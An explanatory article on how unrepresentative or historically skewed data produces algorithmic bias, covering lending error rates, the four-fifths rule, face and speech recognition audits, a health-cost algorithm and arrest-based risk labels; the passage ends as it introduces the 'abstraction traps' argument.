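# Unrepresentative data, AI bias and inequality: what mitigation methods can and cannot fix

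## How a trained model comes to treat groups differently

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people. These systems score, rank or recognise people, for example by estimating whether a borrower will repay, sorting job applications or matching faces to photographs. Most use machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The groups are usually those named in discrimination law, and a characteristic that defines them, such as race, sex, age or disability, is called a protected attribute. Bias can deny people something valuable, such as a loan or a job, which researchers call allocative harm. It can also cause representational harm, for example by repeating a stereotype, even when nobody loses a loan or a job.

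A model can be accurate on average and still disadvantage one group, which is the starting premise of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026).

### From past records to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses lending as its running example. A lender starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the facts available when the person applied (income, occupation, debts, number of credit cards), and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict ("repaid" or "defaulted"). With 1,000 records, the lender might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and keep 300 for a final test.

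Training searches for the function $f$ with the smallest average error on the training records. In a lending model, $f(x)$ is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an applicant with features $x$ will repay. A loss function measures the error of each score. Cross-entropy, a common choice, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, a score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 if the borrower repaid and 2.30 if the borrower defaulted. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in whichever direction lowers the average loss.

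The lender turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold $\tau$ and approving everyone who scores at or above it. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as $\hat{y} = \mathbb{I}[f(x) \geq \tau]$, where $\hat{y}$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Raising the threshold turns away more people who would have repaid, while lowering it approves more people who will not repay. Where to set it depends on how harmful each mistake is and to whom, since applicants mostly fear an undeserved refusal and the lender mostly fears a bad loan.

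### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

In this invented example, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a lender that uses the same model and threshold for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 150 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 50 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 350 |
| **Base rate** (would repay) | 80% | 60% |
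| **Selection rate** (approved) | 80% | 50% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 25% |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 12.5% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 90% | 90% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here repayment, which is 800 of 1,000 in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, here a loan. The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay but are refused, 80 of 800 in group A and 150 of 600 in group B. A creditworthy applicant from group B is therefore two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused as one from group A. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default but still get a loan, 80 of 200 in group A and 50 of 400 in group B. Positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay, 720 of 800 in group A and 450 of 500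 in group B, or 90% in both groups.

A lender who looked only at that last line would conclude that the model treats the two groups alike, even though group B fares worse on false negatives, the error that harms loan applicants. When a model predicts rearrest instead, false positives are the error that harms the person concerned. Researchers have turned several of these comparisons into formal fairness criteria, which can conflict.

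The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender can observe. A lender's own records contain only the two "approved" rows, which are enough to calculate the positive predictive value but not the false negative rate or the base rate.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B it is 50 / 80 = 0.625. Under the "four-fifths rule", US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, and the invented lender falls below that threshold.

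A perfect model would also have a low impact ratio here. If the lender approved exactly those who will repay, it would approve 800 people from group A and 600 from group B, for a ratio of 0.75, even though every error rate would be zero. The impact ratio measures unequal results, whatever produced them, so a low value does not by itself show that the model makes more mistakes about one group.

The four-fifths rule was written for hiring and promotion, not for loans. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, includes it in guidelines that date from 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can also count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger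 gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

Those exceptions matter in practice. If a firm hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but the whole gap is two people. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio passes comfortably at 0.96, yet chance alone would produce a gap that size only about once in two hundred tries. Ferrara objects to fixed cut-offs because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) nevertheless relies on the ratio because it measures the size of the gap, whereas with thousands of applicants even trivial differences pass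 a significance test. But at any sample size, the ratio hardly moves when nearly everyone succeeds. Approval rates of 99% and 95% give 0.96, although the second group is refused five times as often.

A low ratio also does not settle whether a practice is illegal. In US law, disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes computer scientists who equate a low ratio with disparate impact. Under Title VII, the employment statute, a claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can reply that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

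In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they attach liability to unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions. The opinion noted that the guidelines were still in effect. As of July, the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescission would leave the statute in place, along with private or state claims under it. Auditing research still uses the measure. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), from August, counts a ratio below 0.80 as a failure.

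### Where unequal treatment enters

The table doesn't show why the model misses more of group B's good borrowers. In their framework, Suresh and Guttag identify seven possible sources of harm, arising at stages from data collection to use. They object to the catch-all phrase "biased data" because it treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it.

Representation bias concerns who is in the data. The lender may have trained on borrowers from another city, or from thirty years ago, or only on people who got past an earlier screening. Underrepresentation can do damage even in a perfect sample. If group B makes up 5% of borrowers and of records alike, the average loss that training minimises is

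$$L = 0.95\,L_A + 0.05\,L_B,$$

and an adjustment that improves the fit for group A lowers the total even if it worsens the fit for group B by up to nineteen times as much. The model also has less to go on. An average taken over 50 records carries more than four times the sampling error of one taken over 950.

Measurement bias concerns what the lender records. Creditworthiness can't be recorded directly, so the label "repaid" serves as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome really wanted. Bias arises when the lender records outcomes differently by group. Suppose the lender watches group B's accounts more closely, or handles their paperwork worse, and enters 60 of the 600 good borrowers as defaulters. This is called label bias. Group B's recorded repayment rate is now 54% instead of 60%, and collecting ten times as many records would only make the 54% more precise. In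 an earlier draft, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag contrast this with purely random error, which they expect to cancel out given enough data. That holds for a numerical label whose errors average to zero, but random error in a feature makes the feature look less informative than it is, even with more data.

Historical bias remains even when sampling and recording are flawless. If past exclusion left group B with lower savings and less secure work, its members may default more often, and an accurate model will reproduce that disadvantage in its predictions.

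A feature is also called a proxy when it reveals a protected attribute, as a postcode can reveal race in a segregated city. Deleting the race column from a lender's data therefore achieves little. Ferrara calls the approach naive because the remaining features still encode race.

Two more sources of bias arise when the model is fitted. Aggregation bias occurs when one model covers groups for which the same feature means different things. Irregular income may indicate risk among office workers but not among seasonal workers, and a single rule for both can fit only the larger group, or neither. Learning bias comes from the choice of objective or model. For example, a model compressed to use less computing power tends to preserve the patterns of the most frequent cases and lose those of rare ones.

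The last two arise in testing and use. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data do not resemble the people the system will serve, or when a summary figure obscures differences between groups. In the lending example, the model is right about 84% of group A and 80% of group B, so the lender could report 82% overall, which would not reveal the gap in wrongful refusals. Deployment bias occurs when people use the system for something other than its purpose. For example, a lender might set interest rates using a score designed to help loan officers decide whether to approve a loan, or an officer might follow the score only when it confirms a hunch.

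The sources of bias overlap, and one system can have several, but distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag give a hypothetical example. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the results improve. A co-worker finds that a hiring model trained on human ratings of candidates scores women lower, and tries the same remedy. Adding data on more women doesn't change the model's behavior, because the problem is in the ratings.

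### Three meanings of "amplify"

People who say that AI amplifies inequality may have any of three comparisons in mind, and the answers need not agree.

One comparison is between the gap in the model's decisions and the gap in its data. In the lending example, repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points between the groups (80% against 60%) and approval rates differ by 30 (80% against 50%), so the model has widened the gap.

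Another comparison is between the model and the human decisions it replaces. If loan officers used to approve 800 of the same applicants from group A and 400 from group B, a gap of 40 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.5, then the same model has narrowed the gap.

The gap between groups may change over years of use, because lending decisions affect people's circumstances, which later data then record. The effect is hard to foresee. If repaid loans build credit histories, group A gains 720 of them to group B's 450, and the gap may widen. But *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one who was refused a loan, and group A has 80 defaults to group B's 50. If the lender retrains its model on its own loans, it will have 800 records from group A and 500 from group B, so group B will fall from half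 of the applicants to 38% of the training set. Both groups will show a repayment rate of 90%, and the records will omit the applicants who would have repaid but were refused, 80 from group A and 150 from group B.

Some people think the main problem is that people are missing from the data, and that including them would close most of the gap between groups. Others think the records describe an unequal world, sometimes accurately and sometimes with a slant, so more records of the same kind will perpetuate the inequality. A third group compares the model with a loan officer rather than with an ideal, and argues that the model can be the fairer of the two. They disagree about what causes the gaps, how models compare with human judgment, which definition of fairness a system should meet, and how much it has helped to correct the data, the training or the final decisions.

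## The view that missing data about some groups is the cause

On this view, a system works worse for a group mainly because its developers trained and tested it on too few of that group's members. Ordinary training on unbalanced data will produce a gap even if nobody is prejudiced and every record is correct.

### How the majority sets the rule

Suppose a developer must choose one of two score cutoffs to apply to everyone. Cutoff A suits the majority, while cutoff B suits the majority and the minority about equally.

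| | Errors, majority | Errors, minority | Overall, 90/10 mix | Overall, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff A | 10% | 30% | **12%** | 20% |
| Cutoff B | 14% | 12% | 13.8% | **13%** |

If 90% of the records come from the majority, cutoff A has the lower average error, 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. Training therefore picks cutoff A, although it fails the minority three times as often as the majority. With the same people and cutoffs but records split evenly between the groups, cutoff B has a much lower average error, so training picks it instead. The choice changes when the minority reaches 2/11 of the records, or about 18%.

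If the system's future users are also 90% majority, cutoff A makes fewer mistakes, 120 per thousand people against 138. The minority is then small but not underrepresented in the data, and a developer who prefers B has decided that 18 fewer points of error for the minority justify 4 more for the majority. If half the users will come from the minority, cutoff A is the wrong choice even for a developer who cares only about total errors.

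A more flexible model could avoid this conflict by learning a separate pattern for each group, but it would need enough examples of each. Having few examples from a group also makes a gap in error rates harder to detect. In a test set of 300 people with 30 from the minority, a measured minority error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%. The majority's error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of only about 4 points either way.

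### Faces that the benchmarks left out

The best-known evidence comes from tests of software that guesses whether a face is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined two existing benchmarks, the photo collections researchers use to measure accuracy. In one, built by a US government programme to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program could misclassify all of those women and still score above 95%.

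Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the skin types, on a six-point scale that the study divided into lighter and darker halves. The products made these errors:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
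| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the result by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and none of the other members.

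None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the study shows that darker-skinned women were underrepresented in benchmarks but can only suggest that they were underrepresented in training sets. Dark skin alone also doesn't explain the Face++ results, because that product did best on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the training photographs. That would still be a shortage of data, but balancing the set by skin colour alone might not fix it.

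In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' updated products (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). Errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Errors on lighter-skinned men did not increase, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the service worse for anyone. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

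This is strong evidence that the gaps could be fixed, but weaker evidence of how the companies fixed them. A commentator in *Communications of the ACM* noted that the comparison doesn't prove the first audit prompted the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes Microsoft's gains to balancing its datasets. But the companies did not publish the make-up of the new data, and they may have changed the models at the same time.

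### Where the developer's faces come from

Face recognition is a different task from guessing a person's sex. It compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. The algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people. If the developer trained the algorithm on few faces from some group, it may not have learned the features that tell members of that group apart, so photographs of two different members get similarity scores that are too high.

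The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit to it. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government files. The rate of false positives, where the algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, it was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rate of false negatives, where the algorithm fails to match two photographs of one person, usually varied by a factor of less than three and depended more on photo quality.

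Some algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, producing low false positive rates for them. NIST also reported no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces for some algorithms developed in Asia. This is probably the best evidence for the missing-data view in face recognition. NIST tested all the algorithms on the same photographs, so neither the cameras nor some inherent difficulty of East Asian faces can explain why the ranking of the groups depended on where the developer worked. Developers in China presumably had more Chinese faces to train on. Grother called the result "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data may give more equitable outcomes, but stressed that the tests had not examined causes.

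Large gaps remain in newer algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, tests algorithms on pairs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. Each algorithm's threshold is set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, a rate 358 times as high before rounding. That ratio compares the best and worst of 50 small groups, which exaggerates chance differences. Averages over broader groups are steadier. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Mislabelled photographs, which may be more common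 in some countries' files, could also inflate these figures. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the company sees a racial gap closer to 1.5 times in practice.

NIST also tests searches for one face in a database, here of about 350,000 people. Among the examples in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, the most uneven algorithm has about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With the most even one, no group has more than 3 times as many. Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match. If false matches occur only between women from the same region, the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of roughly 60.

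Some developers do far better than others on the same faces, and some have improved. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that each submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed the relative gaps by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's widened and the other four had mixed records. Because the companies keep their training data secret, nobody outside them can tell how much of the progress came from adding faces to the data. NIST lists underrepresentation in training data as a possible cause of unequal scores, but attributes false positives primarily to anatomical similarity between faces.

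### Voices and accents

Speech recognition offers a closer look at which part of a system fails. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 excerpts from each group by the speaker's age and sex and by length. Their measure was the word error rate,

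$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and every product had a large gap. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts failed, against 1.6% of the white speakers'.

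A recogniser of this kind has an acoustic model, which learns from recordings how words sound, and a language model, which learns from text which words tend to follow which. Koenecke and colleagues tested both for the fault. The products' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words that either group used, so vocabulary was not the problem. Grammar was not the problem on the whole either, because the Black speakers' sentences were easier on average for three publicly available language models to predict, although phrases such as "he a pastor" were harder. The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers (13% against 7% for Microsoft, the most accurate product). This suggests that the fault is in the acoustic models, and Koenecke and colleagues named too little audio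 from Black speakers as the likely cause.

The pattern across cities fits that diagnosis. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used relatively few features of African American English, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 at the two sites with white speakers. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used these features about four times as often per word as in Rochester, the median was 0.38. However, all the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region may account for some of the difference.

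Speech recognisers have since become much more accurate, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. With OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the error rate was 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference small enough to be chance. With Qwen3-1.7B, the rate for Black speakers (8.5%) was about three times the rate for white speakers (2.8%), but both were lower than Whisper's, so a Black user would be better off with Qwen3 even though Whisper looks fairer.

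Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They compared standard American or British speech with the accent that the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Some new systems were far worse on a minority accent than their predecessors, in one case by 65 points.

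This does not by itself refute the view, because newer recognisers generally learn from more recordings, but those recordings may not cover a broader range of speakers. Multiplying every group's records by ten would leave the mix in the two-cutoff example at 90/10, and training would still choose cutoff A. Developers also had little reason to notice the problem, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations they published for these systems took any account of accent diversity. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in open text collections, and that the usual quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. A larger collection put through the same filters would have the same imbalance.

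Other results are harder to explain by missing data. Mojarad and Tang measured how two features of African American English affect speech recognition: dropping a final consonant ("tes'" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer mistakes overall, but the extra errors that came with each feature did not consistently shrink. They also cite an earlier study of Irish, in which a recogniser trained on data balanced by dialect still performed unequally across dialects. Equal amounts of data may not be enough if one dialect is harder to learn than another.

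### People with too little data for any answer

Data can be missing when a system makes a decision, as well as from its training set. The system may have too little information about someone to produce any output, which Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, calls algorithmic exclusion. It affects people who leave few digital traces, including people without internet access, new immigrants, and survivors of domestic violence who live under another name. Tucker argues that poverty and isolation cause much of this lack of data, so "data deserts" form around the people fairness rules are supposed to protect.

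Audits easily miss exclusion, because an error rate normally covers only the people who received a prediction. The *Gender Shades* re-audit left out photographs in which the software failed to find a face. In the lending example, the model wrongly refused 150 of the 600 creditworthy applicants in group B, or 25%. If the lender had also turned away 60 other creditworthy applicants from the group because they had no credit file to score, the true error rate would be 210 of 660, or 32%, but the model's measured rate would stay at 25%. Tucker proposes that regulators treat exclusion as a harm equal in importance to bias and discrimination, so that audits would have to count such people.

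A bigger training set would not help a lender assess an applicant who has no credit record, because other people's records contain no information about that applicant. The lender would need another source of information about the person, such as rent payments, or a loan officer who can decide without a score.

### What should happen if the view is right

The view can be tested, because it implies that broader data should close the gaps. Adding records from the group with the higher error rate should reduce that group's errors more than adding the same number of records in the old proportions. Accuracy for the majority should fall little or not at all, provided that the model is flexible enough to learn both groups' patterns. If two developers use similar methods but draw their data from different populations, each one's system should be most accurate for the people best represented in its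 data, as seems to have happened with face recognition in China.

Audits of commercial products can't establish whether missing data causes the bias, because companies change their data, models and thresholds together and disclose little about any of them. Experiments that vary only the composition of the training set test this more directly, but the Federation of American Scientists describes their results as conflicting.

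The prediction also assumes that the added records are correct. This is usually safe to assume for faces and voices, because two photographs either show the same person or don't, and a careful listener can write down what a speaker said. It is less safe for loans, arrests and job ratings, where the label depends on how an institution treated the person.

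## The view that the data records an unequal world

A model can disadvantage a group even when its training data includes every group in its true proportion. On this view, this happens because the data records past decisions by people and institutions, and the living conditions those decisions helped create. A model that learns the data accurately will reproduce both.

Barocas and Selbst made the best-known version of this argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), using hiring as their main example. They had summarised it a year earlier in written testimony to the EEOC.

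### Choosing what to predict

An employer wants "good" employees, but a model can only predict something specific and measurable, such as length of service, sales or a supervisor's rating. Different measures can favour different people. Suppose women leave a firm sooner because its managers rarely promote them. A model that predicts length of service will correctly predict shorter service for women and rank them lower. Barocas and Selbst argue that an employer has to consider such effects when it chooses what the model will predict, because it may be unable to avoid them later.

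The past cases may also reflect biased judgments. If managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges, or gave disabled workers lower ratings than colleagues who performed equally well, the system is trained with those judgments as the correct answers. Discrimination can also cause underrepresentation, since an employer that turned a group away has few records of its members at work. So evidence that a group is underrepresented does not rule out unequal treatment as the cause.

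Even with fair labels, the features may be too coarse. Employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university partly because they can learn it for free. If a group's members attend well-known universities less often, employers who rely on that feature will overlook many competent applicants from the group. Some companies have found such candidates by gathering more detailed information, but doing so costs money, and an employer may prefer to accept more mistakes about a small group.

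Proxies are harder to deal with because they can be accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It discarded the feature because residential segregation ties distance to race, while other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious rule for deciding when a feature is relevant enough to justify using it despite its correlation with a protected attribute. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, notes that programmers who want to delete every proxy for race will find no agreement on what counts as one. Income, for example, correlates with race but also affects whether a borrower can repay.

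Ferrara proposes a way to detect when a model uses proxies. For each decision, an auditor calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, then trains a second model to predict the person's protected attribute from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the features affect scores differently across groups. This can happen even when selection rates are equal, because a group may gain from one feature what it loses from another. The test does not show whether the difference is justified, so it leaves Evolv's question unanswered.

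US employment law has the same gap. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that do so because they are "too good". An employer may struggle to defend an inaccurate model, but a court may well accept one that accurately predicts something that matters for the job, even when the prediction relies on an existing inequality.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

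The most thoroughly documented case comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label its developer had chosen and the patients' medical records.

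The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care will cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above the 55th.

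Obermeyer and colleagues examined whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

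An auditor comparing the scores with actual costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The model already predicted Black patients' costs well, so more records of them would not have closed the gap. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

The bias arose because equally ill patients did not receive the same care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had fewer specialist visits and planned operations, and more emergency care and dialysis. This gap does not appear in the overall averages, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more ($8,442 against $7,540). The study lists possible reasons for the lower spending, including transport, inflexible jobs,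 mistrust and discrimination by doctors, but does not measure how much each contributed.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer choice by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This often-quoted figure measures the size of the distortion, but no working model could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used illness data from the year being predicted, which a model would not have, and did not promote sicker white patients from below the cutoff.

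A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
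| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the selected patients accounted for more of the illness in the population. The model got worse only at finding expensive patients, so changing the label has a downside for a hospital that mainly wants to find those patients, but not for one that wants to reach the sickest people.

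Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same share of each band of scores but picked the patients at random. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, in a test on the company's data. The improved version was still at the planning stage when the study appeared.

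Seven years later, Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than the governance needed to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. He urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and to audit tools for equity before buying them. Without knowing which label the vendor chose and having an independent measure of health, a hospital could repeat the cost comparison and conclude that the tool was unbiased. Runquist also notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

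### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the most famous example of a model learning from past inequality, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to Dastin, Amazon began building the software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs that contained "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's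 colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon told Reuters that recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

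The case shows why deleting a few revealing words is a weak remedy, but the cause of the bias is less clear. The software may have learned from hiring decisions that favoured men, or it may have had too few examples of successful women to recognise their CVs. Knowing exactly what outcome the models learned to predict would help to separate the two explanations, but Dastin does not report it. A more basic fault was that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Dastin's sources said Amazon shut it down with results coming out "almost at random".

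### Why arrests are a poor label for crime

Courts and police forces use models to estimate who will commit a crime, but most crimes leave no record of who committed them. Developers usually settle for arrests. If wrongful arrests are left aside,

$$P(\text{arrest}) = P(\text{offence}) \times P(\text{arrest} \mid \text{offence}).$$

The chance that an offence leads to an arrest depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence. If police arrest 20 of the offenders in one district and 40 in the other, the arrest rates are 2% and 4%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate residents of the second district as twice as risky, although residents of both districts offend equally often.

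Testing the model against later arrests would not reveal the mistake, because those arrests are biased in the same way. In the hospital study, blood tests and diagnoses provided a second measure of illness, but criminal records offer few such checks. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that a person's number of previous offences, a common feature in these models, can also reflect biased policing. Using convictions doesn't solve the problem either, because some defendants plead guilty to avoid the risk of a harsher sentence at trial.

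The distortion probably varies by crime. Police learn of most murders wherever they occur, but they find drug possession mainly where they search for it. A model that predicts arrest for serious violence therefore has a better label than one that predicts arrest for any crime, though it has fewer cases to learn from. If police also use a model to decide where to patrol, its predictions can affect the next set of arrests.

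The same weakness affects attempts to audit risk scores. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) cites studies of two criminal-justice tools in which women were rearrested less often than men with the same score. The institute concludes that the tools, which developers built and tested mainly on men, overstate women's risk. This is reasonable, but it assumes that rearrest is a fair measure of reoffending. If police overlook a larger share of women's offences than of men's, the tools overstate women's risk by less than it appears.

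### The case for looking beyond the algorithm

Some critics think even a search for better labels defines the problem too narrowly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that computer scientists usually treat a system as inputs, a model and outputs, and leave out the people and institutions around it. The paper describes five "abstraction traps" that result from this omission.

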